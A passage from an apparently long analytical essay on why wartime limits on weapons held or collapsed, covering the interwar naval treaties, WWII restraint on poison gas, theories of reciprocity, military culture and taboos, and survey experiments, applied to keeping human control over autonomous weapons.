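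The case for the treaties is that Britain, the United States and Japan began no battleships between 1923 and 1936. Without the limits, Japan might have built a fleet much closer in size to the American one, because Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships and did not even build the American navy up to the strength the treaties allowed. That reluctance suggests that the wish to save money explains some of the restraint credited to the treaties. Japan also had strong financial reasons to limit its fleet, since its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget in 1921. But a government can save money more easily when it knows that its rivals have promised to do the same.

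The delay is therefore real, but the treaties were only partly responsible for it. They were unlikely to do more, because the limits suited each government only while it preferred a cheaper navy to a larger share of naval power. Japan's leaders changed their minds in the early 1930s, after the army seized Manchuria and officers who resented the ratios gained influence in the navy.

### Why ships differ from rules of conduct

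A battleship took three or four years to build, in a shipyard that foreigners could watch or at least ask about, so two years' notice of withdrawal from a treaty was a useful warning. Other powers could also respond to ships they had seen. Britain and the United States answered Japan's Mogami class with large cruisers of their own, each carrying twelve or fifteen 6-inch guns. By contrast, the American navy abandoned the submarine rules with one message, sent a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and other states could not have prepared for that by counting ships or weapons.

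A limit on how many autonomous weapons a state could own would have some of the advantages of a naval treaty, although cheap drones are much harder to count than battleships. A promise that a person will approve each attack has none of those advantages, because rivals cannot see the approval and a government could stop requiring it overnight.

The naval limits also ended as war approached, so they were never tested by fighting between the parties, and their drafters had not expected them to survive it. Under the 1922 treaty, a state in a war that affected its naval defence could give notice and suspend almost all its obligations. The only exceptions were the bans on turning ships marked for scrap back into warships and on seizing warships under construction for another party. The 1936 treaty had a similar clause covering all its obligations, and Britain used it when war came in September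 1939.

Japan's notice of 1934 is a more useful precedent for human control than Britain's suspension of 1939. Japan announced its withdrawal from the limits seven years before it attacked the United States, while its planners were still designing the ships they wanted. A government that expects a major war has the same reason to drop a restriction on autonomous weapons early, since its forces need time to buy the weapons and train with them. The Pentagon's directive has no notice period, so other states might get much less warning than Japan gave.

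## Poison gas, the limit that mostly held

Poison gas is the strongest historical evidence that a limit on weapons can last through a major war. European armies broke the first ban on it within nine months of going to war in 1914. In the Second World War, apart from a few small incidents, the main powers did not use gas against one another, even though they had stockpiled about half a million tons. But this restraint did not protect the Ethiopians, the Chinese or the people whom Germany murdered with gas in its camps.

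### From Ypres to the Geneva Protocol

In 1899 a group of states signed the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC), promising not to use "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. All the major powers except the United States ratified it, according to Military Wiki's *Hague Convention of 1907*. The wording did not cover shells that held both gas and shrapnel, because spreading gas was not their sole object, or gas released from containers on the ground, because it involved no projectile.

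On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine over French, Algerian and Canadian positions. Germany's defenders argued correctly that the declaration covered projectiles, not cylinders, but the Hague regulations also banned poison, and critics thought this ban covered chlorine however an army released it. The legal argument hardly affected what followed. Lord Kitchener, the British war secretary, denounced the attack and promptly got the cabinet's permission to use gas too, according to the Scottish newspaper The Herald. British troops released chlorine from cylinders at Loos that September. In 1916 both sides were firing shells filled with lethal gas, which the declaration plainly prohibited. By the end of the war, according to the environmental scientist von Hippel (2022), a quarter of all artillery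 shells contained chemicals, and gas had killed or injured nearly 1.3 million soldiers.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol closed both gaps by banning the use of poisonous gases and of "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however delivered. *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* (Maskell, 2026) points out that it left states free to develop and produce gas. By 1939 about forty states had joined, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union, Poland and China. The United States and Japan had signed but not ratified. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Chemical Society and several veterans' groups had persuaded the Senate not to approve the treaty.

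Whether a state had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol was a poor guide to whether it would use gas. Italy was a party and used it, while the United States was not a party and refrained.

### Opponents who could not reply

Italian aircraft began dropping and spraying mustard gas on Ethiopian troops in December 1935. Mustard burns the skin as well as the lungs, and many of the Ethiopians fought barefoot. Both countries belonged to the Protocol. Italy defended its use of gas as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Ethiopia had no gas of its own and no other way to deter further attacks. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, and it added no serious penalty for the gas.

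Japan used gas in China between 1937 and 1945, starting mainly with irritants and later using mustard. China was a party to the Protocol but had little gas of its own. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate if Japan continued, but the United States never did. By mid-1942 British officers had reports that left little doubt about Japanese gas attacks, but the army preferred to ignore them because a British response might have led Japan to use gas in India, which was poorly protected. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) adds that the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

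Japan used gas against American and British troops only in a handful of minor incidents. Its army therefore treated the rule differently depending on whether its opponent could retaliate with gas. This pattern began before the Protocol and continued after the war. SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological warfare, lists known or alleged uses of gas in Morocco in the 1920s and Yemen in the 1960s, also against opponents with little or no gas.

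### Why the main powers held back

When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, and both prepared to retaliate. The threats became more explicit as the war went on. In May 1942 Churchill promised to retaliate if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and German propagandists responded by threatening Britain with "a fearful revenge". According to a State Department note (Dunn, 1943, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*), Roosevelt saw no need in April 1943 to add to a new British warning. He changed his mind that June and declared that the United States would never use gas first but would answer any gas attack in kind.

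The British chiefs of staff disliked even the promise to Stalin. They feared it might start a gas war at once, and many of them objected that Britain could not verify Soviet reports that Germany had used gas.

Neither Britain nor Germany was ready for a gas war at the start. Britain's stocks were small in 1940, and Churchill complained for months about slow production. Germany had discovered tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than the gases of 1918, but its newest agents were not yet in a form that troops could use (Legro, 2000, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*). Germany's quick victories with tanks and aircraft then gave it little reason to hurry.

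By the time the stocks were large, Germany had become the more vulnerable side. In May 1943 Hitler discussed gas with Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben, which had developed the nerve agent tabun. Hitler believed that only Germany had it, but Ambros told him, wrongly, that the Allies also knew of nerve agents and could make more of them. Von Hippel suggests that Ambros may have been misled when American journals stopped publishing certain research, which the censors were actually withholding to protect work on the insecticide DDT. Hitler was deterred partly by this mistaken belief, though the Allies did have plenty of mustard gas and the bombers to deliver it.

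Gas would have been most useful to a defender, because it contaminates ground, slows an advancing army and can easily hit troops crowded on a beach. But a country facing invasion has often lost control of the air, which exposes it to retaliation. Germany was in this position when the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944. Churchill called those beaches the greatest temptation the Germans had ever faced, and he thought only fear of retaliation had stopped them from using gas.

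Many officers also disliked gas for professional reasons. Legro describes a British army that resented civilian chemists and the special privileges of gas units. German commanders planned for fast movement, and gas would have filled their supply lines with heavy equipment and slowed their own troops. American officers complained that gas drifted with the wind and that masks and protective clothing made it indecisive, according to The New York Review of Books. The British air force was more open to gas but did not want it to displace high explosives and incendiaries. As a result, few senior officers pressed their governments to start using gas.

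### Plans and accidents

The restraint came close to breaking several times. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed or injured several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units in the Soviet Union sent in five reports of gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns. Their superiors decided that the reports lacked objective evidence.

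Britain made the most serious plan to use gas first. On 15 June 1940, soon after the evacuation from Dunkirk, General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying German troops with gas from the air if they landed, even if Germany had not used it. He argued that spray could act faster and over a wider area than explosives, and that Britain should not hesitate when its existence was at stake. The director of home defence replied that Britain would throw away the "incalculable moral advantage of keeping our pledges" for a minor surprise, and would then suffer retaliation on a crowded island. Major General Henderson, of Dill's staff, wrote that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won".

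Churchill sided with Dill. On 30 June he wrote that there was "no need to wait for the enemy to adopt such methods". The air force prepared squadrons to spray the beaches, and Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas* describes a draft directive for Northern Ireland that would also have allowed gas against members of the Irish Republican Army who helped the invaders. By 28 September Churchill's instruction was "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply", according to the Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). He was writing about German civilians, so he may not have ruled out using gas first on a British beach. Germany never invaded, so nobody can know whether Britain would have kept its promise.

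On 2 December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit the American ship John Harvey, which was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany began a gas war. Mustard mixed with the burning oil on the water, where many sailors were swimming. Doctors did not know the men had been exposed to mustard, so they wrapped them in blankets without washing off the contaminated oil. The medical report counted 617 injured servicemen, of whom 83 died. Legro puts the dead at about 1,000, but he appears to include people killed by the raid itself. Nobody counted the civilians killed by the gas. The Allies censored the news, and when it leaked, they prepared a statement admitting the accident and repeating that they would not use gas first.

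Legro also tells of a German shell that hit an Allied gas store at Anzio, on the Italian coast, and sent a cloud toward the German lines. The Allied commander explained that the release was an accident to his German counterpart, who believed him. The story comes from one British official's recollection, so it is weaker evidence than Bari.

In a minute of 6 July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London and the Allies still confined to a small part of Normandy, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using poison gas would be worthwhile. He would use it only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed moral objections as a question of fashion, like the length of women's skirts, arguing that everyone had used gas in the last war and everyone now bombed cities. He was prepared to "drench" the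 cities of the Ruhr with gas.

The chiefs replied in late July with a list of about sixty German cities but advised against starting chemical warfare. They did not believe it would decisively affect the war's result or length, and they thought it could slow the Allied advance. Churchill gave way on 29 July, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He wanted the question raised again if the situation got worse, but it improved.

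American planners had fewer reasons to fear gas in the Pacific. In 1938 they had approved a plan for war with Japan that allowed gas from the first day, according to Trefz's *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare, Part IV*. In the last year of the war, American troops were fighting Japanese soldiers who held out in caves and tunnels. Stanley Lovell, an American intelligence scientist, claimed in his memoirs that Roosevelt vetoed a plan to use gas on Iwo Jima. In May 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested using it against isolated Japanese strongpoints, and the army tested gas on caves in Utah. Japan surrendered before the Americans had to decide whether to use gas in the invasion planned for November.

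### Deterrence or a norm

Lewis (2013), a British MP who has written on wartime planning, argues in *Churchill and Gas* that mutual deterrence alone kept gas off the battlefield. He points out that the chiefs of staff rejected gas in 1944 entirely on military grounds, and that the Nazis gassed Jews, who could not hit back, but did not gas enemy armies. The gassing of Jews is very strong evidence that Hitler had no moral objection to gas. But we can't tell from the chiefs' 1944 report how much moral objections mattered to them, because Churchill had told them to leave morality out. His own complaint about the parsons suggests that he thought such objections mattered.

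The argument of June 1940 is better evidence for a norm, a shared belief that using gas is wrong. Dill's critics mentioned retaliation, but they also cared about Britain's promises and moral position, even while expecting an invasion. Deterrence explains the American restraint of 1945 even less well. Germany had surrendered, Japan could not bomb American cities, and the Americans were already burning Japanese cities and attacking caves with flamethrowers. But Japan could still have used gas on American troops or Chinese civilians, and the restraint had to last only three months.

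Iraq's conduct between 1983 and 1991 supports Lewis. It used mustard gas and nerve agents in its war against Iran, although both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, and Iran could not retaliate on a comparable scale. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks, but foreign governments continued to support Iraq. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. In early 1991 Iraq did not use gas against the American-led coalition, which had nuclear weapons. Weeks later Iraqi forces dropped the nerve agent sarin on Shia rebels at home. The speed of Iraq's defeat, among other things, may also have stopped it from gassing the coalition, but a norm against gas would not explain why Iraq used it on the rebels and not on American troops.

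Syria's government also used gas on people who could not respond in kind. In August 2013 sarin killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400, in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. When the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stocks. It later attacked with chlorine and again with sarin. One writer in War on the Rocks concludes that the norm against gas is conditional, since governments react more strongly when the victims are Western. *Syria Hasn't Degraded Deterrence and Nonproliferation Regimes*, also in War on the Rocks, argues that deterrence still works and that Syria does not threaten the wider system of controls. Both claims can be true, because deterrence can protect armed states even if the norm fails to protect anyone else.

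Statistical studies have not settled why the use of gas declined in wars between states. Allison and Herzog (2019), in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, question a finding that norms explain the decline better than deterrence does. They object to how the data were presented and to the neglect of other explanations.

Syria always denied its gas attacks, which suggests that the norm still had some force. But during the Second World War the norm mainly worked alongside deterrence. It helped keep gas unpopular among officers and made using it first look like a grave decision, while fear of retaliation stopped leaders such as Hitler, who did not share the objection to gas.

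### What "no gas at all" had

An army could obey the ban on gas and still attack all its usual targets, because it could shell the same trench with high explosives. The submarine and bombing rules could force crews to let a target go, so obeying them became a greater military disadvantage as the war grew harder, while the disadvantage of obeying the gas ban stayed fairly small.

The ban also required no judgement in the field. British ministers had stretched "military objective" a little at a time, but there are no similar small steps between no gas and a little gas. The economist Thomas Schelling made this a famous example of a focal point, a line that opponents can both keep to without negotiating because it stands out. The line is still unclear for tear gas, which the United States used in large amounts in Vietnam, claiming that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it.

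Gas was also hard to use without orders from the top, because troops needed special munitions and protective equipment that governments tightly controlled. The submarine captain who sank the Athenia and the crews who bombed London by mistake broke their rules with ordinary torpedoes and bombs. Accidents with gas were rarer, and when they happened, both sides wanted to believe that they were accidents.

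A promise that a person will approve each attack is as simple to state as the ban on gas, but it lacks most of these advantages. The same drone may be able to attack with or without approval, and jamming can make waiting for approval a military disadvantage. Many officers also want autonomous weapons, whereas their predecessors were glad to do without gas. The threat of retaliation in kind would also deter less, because a state may gain from abandoning human control even if its enemy does the same.

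## Theories of when states keep their limits in war

Rules on submarine warfare collapsed in both world wars, although they were binding law by the second, while a gas ban weakened by reservations mostly held. Neither the strength of a treaty nor the desperation of a war explains both outcomes. Some scholars instead emphasize how clear the limit is or whether the enemy can retaliate in kind, while others emphasize what armed forces believe about fighting or revulsion at a weapon. Political scientists have also used statistics to test whether ratifying a treaty changes how states fight.

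### Focal points

Enemies who both prefer a limited war may have no trusted way to agree on the limits. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, argued that they can still find limits if one possible line stands out from the rest. Each side has to guess where the other will stop, knowing that the other is guessing too, and both guess the line that stands out.

He tested the idea on small groups of people, who won a prize if their answers matched without discussion. When they had to divide some lost money between its finder and its owner, everyone settled on $11 and $5, a rounded version of a mediator's suggestion, though nothing made that split especially fair. He thought retreats worked the same way. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can drop to 50 and hold there, but if he drops to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. A retreating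 army can likewise make a stand at a river, because there is no other equally obvious place to stop.

In war, this means that a limit should differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. The Korean War had such limits, including a river along the northern border and a de facto ban on atomic weapons. Schelling thought that a limit on the size of atomic weapons, or on their targets, would have been much harder to keep. To illustrate this, he imagined a game in which people separately write down a rule for the use of nuclear weapons and win only if their rules are identical. He predicted that players with simple rules would find partners, while players with elaborate ones would find few or none. He did not claim that the game could prove which limits would last.

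Schelling also argued that a losing state might keep to a limit because, if it broke the one line that both sides recognised, they might not find another in time to stop the war from widening. He therefore thought that one side or both might accept a limited defeat rather than break the rules first.

The histories of gas and bombing fit Schelling's theory well, but the submarine rules fit it less well. The rule that a submarine must bring a ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship was clear, but states broke it anyway. Schelling did not think a clear line was enough, though. He said his analysis showed where to look for limits but gave no strong sense of how likely they were. He also pointed out that a state might refuse to discuss limits in peacetime so that the fear of an unlimited war would keep restraining its enemy.

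Schelling's argument about small nuclear weapons is the most relevant to human control. He argued that the line between nuclear and other weapons rested on a shared expectation that nobody would cross it, whatever the physical effects. He was replying to strategists who held that small nuclear weapons were just a form of artillery. Governments could strengthen the expectation by negotiating a test ban, or weaken it by using nuclear explosives to move earth. He expected that once a state had used nuclear weapons in a limited war, the restraint would be much weaker in any later war.

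The claim that an autonomous drone is only another homing missile resembles the artillery argument and can erode a limit in the same way. Armed forces have for decades owned weapons that pick their own targets, so they do not yet share an expectation that a person will approve every attack. Such an expectation could still develop, as the expectation against using nuclear weapons did after Hiroshima.

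### Reciprocity

Even a clear limit can collapse if one side gains by breaking it. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, starts from the premise that the parties must enforce international law on themselves, so they follow it because they believe it is in their interest. Schelling took a similar view of gas in a later book, *Arms and Influence*. In a passage in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he argued that the Geneva Protocol does not itself explain why Europe's armies did not use it. The Protocol gave them an agreement they could keep if they wanted to, and each side kept it under threat of retaliation.

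A simple model shows when that threat works. Suppose the side that breaks a rule first gains g a week until the enemy answers in kind after d weeks. From then on both sides break the rule, which leaves the first side worse off by c a week than if both had kept it. This lasts until the war ends, T weeks after the first breach. Breaking the rule pays if:

g·d > c·(T − d)

Suppose g = 4, c = 1 and T = 100. If the enemy takes 10 weeks to respond, the first side gains 40 and then loses 90, so it should have kept the rule. If the enemy takes 30 weeks, the first side gains 120 and loses 70. At 20 weeks the gain and the loss are both 80, so the first side benefits from breaking the rule only if d is greater than 20.

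The head start a side needs to gain from breaking a limit is always the same fraction of the remaining war, c/(g + c), which here is a fifth. A government that expects the war to end in 25 weeks would need a head start of just over five weeks. This helps explain Germany's decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. Holtzendorff expected Britain to give in within five months, before American troops could matter. If the enemy can never answer, the head start lasts for the rest of the war and the first side to break the limit loses nothing from retaliation, which was roughly Italy's position in Ethiopia.

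Reciprocity fails completely when c is below zero, meaning that a side is better off with both sides unrestrained than with both restrained. The right-hand side of the inequality is then negative, so that side gains by breaking the rule however quickly the enemy answers. The American submarine campaign against Japan is the clearest example. Japan depended on imports by sea far more than the United States did, so the Americans could accept both sides sinking merchant ships on sight, and a Japanese threat to reply in kind could not have deterred them.

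A further consequence, summarised by the law professor Eric Posner in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, is that a state may break a rule because the rule puts its enemy at a disadvantage, so it cannot expect the enemy to comply. In the model, if one side's c is below zero, both sides will end up breaking the rule anyway, and the other side may want to gain by breaking it first.

The model leaves out a lot. Governments rarely know these quantities and can guess wrong, as Hitler did when he believed the Allies had nerve agents. Neutral countries can also punish a breach, which is why Germany limited its submarine attacks in 1915 and 1916. The delay d also includes the time the enemy needs to notice the breach, which could be long if only a drone's software changes.

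*Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) distinguishes two legal forms of reciprocity: rules that apply only between states with matching commitments, and the right to stop observing a rule after the enemy breaks it. It argues, against the common view, that both still strongly influence how states apply the law. American policy in 2002 supports this. The United States denied prisoner-of-war status to captured members of al-Qaeda, partly because al-Qaeda was not a party to the Geneva Conventions, and to Taliban fighters, partly because of how they fought. In Vietnam, it had treated captured Viet Cong as prisoners of war.

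### Military culture

Reciprocity assumes that each side can tell what the other has done and responds accordingly, but governments responded to some accidents and ignored others. Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about how to fight. These beliefs shape its plans, equipment, training and reading of intelligence. A service that has prepared to use a forbidden method will tend to treat an ambiguous incident as an enemy breach and press for a response, while one that dislikes the method will tend to accept that the incident was an accident.

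His 1994 article compares this explanation with three others, using incidents between Britain and Germany in the Second World War. The first is friction, Carl von Clausewitz's word for the chance and confusion of battle. The second is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety frighten others, so that each may feel pressed to strike first. The third is traditional organisation theory, which holds that armed forces with similar structures behave alike and tend to escalate.

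The table gives Legro's coding. In the middle columns, "yes" means that the theory predicted an accident or an escalation, and in the last column it means that one happened.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Military culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine sinks another, the Oxley | unclear | unclear | yes | yes | yes |
| British submarine meets the liner Bremen | no | no | yes | no | no |
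| German submarine meets the Athenia | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Britain's response to bombs on London | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Germany's response to early British raids | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Britain's response to gas incidents | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Germany's response to gas incidents | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Culture matches all seven outcomes and traditional organisation theory three. Friction and the security dilemma match two each.

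In the submarine cases, crews' behavior depended on what they had learned to attack. German submariners had trained to attack merchant shipping, and one of them sank a passenger liner on the first day of the war with Britain. The Royal Navy regarded submarines mainly as scouts that might occasionally attack warships. In its first submarine accident of the war, on 10 September 1939, one British submarine sank another. In December, the British submarine Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft chased the submarine away. Legro adds that the Bremen was carrying troops, so the Salmon could lawfully have torpedoed it without warning.

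Germany and Britain responded differently to bombing in 1940. When British aircraft began attacking western Germany in May, Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had lost his head, and Germany did not retaliate in kind. Its air force was organised mainly to support the army. When stray German bombs fell on London on 24 August, Britain bombed Berlin the next night. Hugh Trenchard, who shaped the Royal Air Force after the First World War, had taught that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the material damage by 20 to 1, and he was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him. The political scientist George Quester suggested another motive, that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw German bombers away from British fighter bases. Legro replies that there is little direct evidence for this, and that the fighter force was in much better shape on 24 August than it would be two weeks later.

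Legro's book on the same cases, *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), compares culture with the balance of power and the strength of treaties as explanations of when states keep their limits. The strength of treaties predicts the order of collapse badly. No treaty covered bombing, yet Britain and Germany kept their limits on bombing each other's cities for longer than Germany kept the submarine rules. The balance of power also explains bombing poorly. On 7 May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air, so on that theory Britain should have been the side that held back. But Germany broke through in France within days, which left Britain few other ways to attack it, so Britain's change of mind looks less like a product of culture.

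The theory's fit with all seven cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from one war and Legro knew the outcomes when he described the cultures. Some of the cases have other explanations. The captain of the Salmon wrote that he considered himself "bound by international law" and that the navy had specifically stressed this to its submarine commanders. That sounds at least as much like the effect of a rule as of a culture. Hitler's hope of making peace with Britain helps explain German restraint in the air, as Legro partly accepts.

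American submarines are a harder case for Legro. He describes the American navy between the wars as ignoring the submarine despite its potential value against Japan, yet it ordered unrestricted attacks within hours of Pearl Harbor. The pre-war planning that Holwitt documents suggests that its officers were more divided than Legro's description implies. A reviewer quoted by the publisher of Legro's book praised it but thought it left open whose preferences decide policy and where they come from.

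Despite these weaknesses, outsiders can use the theory in peacetime. Legro recommended that civilian experts review operational plans, because a military service's habits limit a government's choices long before a crisis. To assess a commitment to human control, the reviewers could check whether an army's exercises still work when operators must approve each target. If the exercises do not work, the army is likely to press for an exception early in a war.

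### Taboos

Reciprocity cannot explain why a state would hold back against an enemy that is unable to retaliate. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald attribute some of this restraint to a taboo, a belief that civilised states do not use a particular weapon even when it would help them.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price argues that cruelty alone cannot explain why gas became so notorious, because many other weapons are also cruel. He traces its reputation first to 1899, when diplomats banned gas shells before any army had used them on a battlefield, so gas was already considered illegitimate when the First World War began. Governments later came to treat its use as a sign that a state was uncivilised. In his account, the ban had some effect even on armies that broke it, because they felt a need to explain themselves.

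In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald examines American decisions about nuclear weapons in 1945 and in the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars. Vietnam is her most telling case, because the United States failed to win and still did not use nuclear weapons, even though North Vietnam had none. She finds that officials often treated using nuclear weapons as out of the question for moral and political reasons. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They evidently felt constrained by it, and they did not manage to remove it.

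Sceptics answer that the United States also had practical reasons to refrain. North Vietnam offered few good targets, its allies China and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and American leaders did not want to set a precedent. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use", and argues that leaders keep the tradition largely out of concern for their reputation. The distinction affects the forecast because leaders who refrain out of prudence may change their minds when the risks and benefits change, while leaders who find a weapon abhorrent should be slower to do so.

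The history of gas supports the taboo theory less than the history of nuclear weapons does. Italy, Japan and Iraq all used gas against enemies who could not retaliate on the same scale, which is where a taboo should have mattered most. Campaigners against autonomous weapons hope to attach a similar stigma to machines that choose whom to kill before armies depend on them. The 1899 ban on gas also came before armies depended on the weapon, but it did not prevent the attack at Ypres.

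### What the statistics show

Individual wars can illustrate almost any theory, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across many of them. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) compared how well states complied in twentieth-century wars between states, looking separately at issues including gas, prisoners of war and the treatment of civilians. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to follow it, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. When both sides had ratified, they were more likely to respond in kind to each other's conduct.

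Compliance also varied by issue, and it was lower where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules. It was highest for the rules on gas and lowest for those on civilians. One frightened soldier can shoot a prisoner or a villager, while a gas attack needs special munitions and orders. A requirement that operators approve each target would be closer to the rules on prisoners if operators could switch it off themselves, and closer to the rules on gas if only headquarters could.

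In *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, a chapter of *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow (2014) argues that ratifying a treaty leads each side to expect that the other will probably keep the rule. The threat of reciprocity enforces the rule when self-control fails. The book also reports that violations tend to occur early in a war.

That finding does not fit well with the simple model of reciprocity, in which breaking a rule becomes more tempting toward the end of a war because the enemy has less time left to punish it. Many violators probably never intended to comply, or gained even when both sides broke the rule, as with the American navy's order of December 1941. The first weeks of a major war would therefore severely test commitments to human control.

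In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states that had not. This held for democracies and for wars in which both sides had joined the treaty. They found that strategy did matter, with states killing more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against insurgents, in long wars and when they had expansive aims.

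The two results conflict less than they seem to. Morrow's findings cover many issues, and he found the worst compliance on the one that Valentino and his colleagues measured, the deliberate killing of civilians. The conventions also said little about bombing from the air until 1977, so a state could kill huge numbers of civilians by bombing without clearly breaking a treaty it had signed. But the 2006 study does not support the idea that joint ratification protects civilians, and supporters of a human-control treaty should take that seriously.

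Both studies have limits that better data would not easily remove. Governments choose which treaties to ratify, so a state that complies may have intended to do so anyway. The two world wars involved many pairs of enemies, whose conduct was hardly independent. In a review of Morrow's book, the law professor Adam Chilton says its most notable hypothesis is that compliance should be highest when both sides have ratified. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton judges that research on whether the laws of war change behaviour has produced conflicting results, and that the limits of observational studies have stalled progress. He used survey experiments instead.

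Recent wars have made some lawyers more pessimistic. The announcement of a lecture by the law professor Oona Hathaway at the American Academy in Berlin says the law of war failed in the war between Israel and Hamas. It argues that the growing number of wars within states, and between states and armed groups, has pushed the law to breaking point. Reciprocity is usually weak in these conflicts, since an armed group seldom has the same weapons or legal duties as a state. Reciprocity would encourage restraint more in a war between major powers, though each side would also have more to lose.

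### Conditions for restraint

These theories and cases suggest eight conditions that make a limit more likely to last. Meeting some of them is not enough. The submarine rules of 1936 were clear, and the main naval powers had all accepted them, but they broke down in the Second World War.

1. **The line differs in kind from the alternatives.** Both sides can state it in a sentence and tell when someone has crossed it. "A person approves each target" comes closer to this than "appropriate levels of human judgment".
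2. **Each side would be worse off if both dropped the limit.** A state with better software, more drones or fewer soldiers than its enemy might expect to gain from dropping human control, even if the enemy did the same.
3. **Each side can detect a breach and answer it quickly.** In the example above, the enemy had to answer within a fifth of the remaining war.
4. **Forces can do the same job by permitted means.** Armies without gas still had high explosives. A jammed drone that has to wait for approval may have no substitute.
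5. **The armed services do not prefer the forbidden method.** Their plans, budgets and training matter more here than their public statements.
6. **Breaking the limit takes a decision at the top.** Junior officers then cannot easily break it by mistake or in anger, and the enemy has more reason to believe that an accident was an accident.
7. **Leaders expect to pay a price beyond the enemy's reply.** Neutral states, allies or their own public might impose it, or the leaders themselves might find the act abhorrent.
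8. **Both sides have ratified the same binding rule.** The evidence for this condition is mixed, and Morrow's findings suggest that a state's own ratification makes a difference only if it is a democracy.

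## What survey experiments show about public and elite support for limits

Leaders are more likely to keep a limit in wartime if they expect punishment for breaking it, possibly from their own voters. Political scientists have tested this possibility with survey experiments. Respondents read a short account of an imaginary war, often written as a news story, and say whether they approve of an attack or which of two options they prefer. The researchers randomly assign versions of the story that differ in one detail, such as how likely a nuclear strike is to succeed or how many soldiers a ground war would kill, so a clear difference in the answers must come from that detail.

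Survey experiments measure such differences better than overall support, which can change a lot depending on how the question is worded. This matters for the experiments on nuclear weapons, where researchers using almost the same scenario have reached opposite conclusions about the public.

### Nuclear weapons and the Iran experiments

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed, about half preferred the nuclear one. The paper concluded that Americans had a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, with few signs of a taboo. People who opposed using them seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent for other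 states.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) describes an experiment with a scenario closer to August 1945. Iran attacks an American ship and kills thousands of service members, the United States invades, and the war bogs down. Respondents chose between marching on Tehran, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, and bombing the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. The sample was 780 adults, according to The Journalist's Resource. They were divided among at least three versions of the experiment, so each version had 260 respondents or fewer and every percentage could be off by six points or more.

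Carpenter and Montgomery (2020, *The Stopping Power of Norms*) repeated the conventional version of an earlier survey experiment with 2,500 Americans but asked the question differently. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports their results, and *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* and The Journalist's Resource report those of the earlier experiment.

| Study | Strike on the Iranian city | Share choosing the strike |
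|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Conventional, 100,000 killed | 67% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear, 2 million killed | 48% |
| Carpenter and Montgomery | Conventional, 100,000 killed, forced choice | 57% |
| Carpenter and Montgomery | The same, after a question about the ethics of attacking civilians | 46% |
| Carpenter and Montgomery | The same, respondents say in their own words what they would do as president | 34% |

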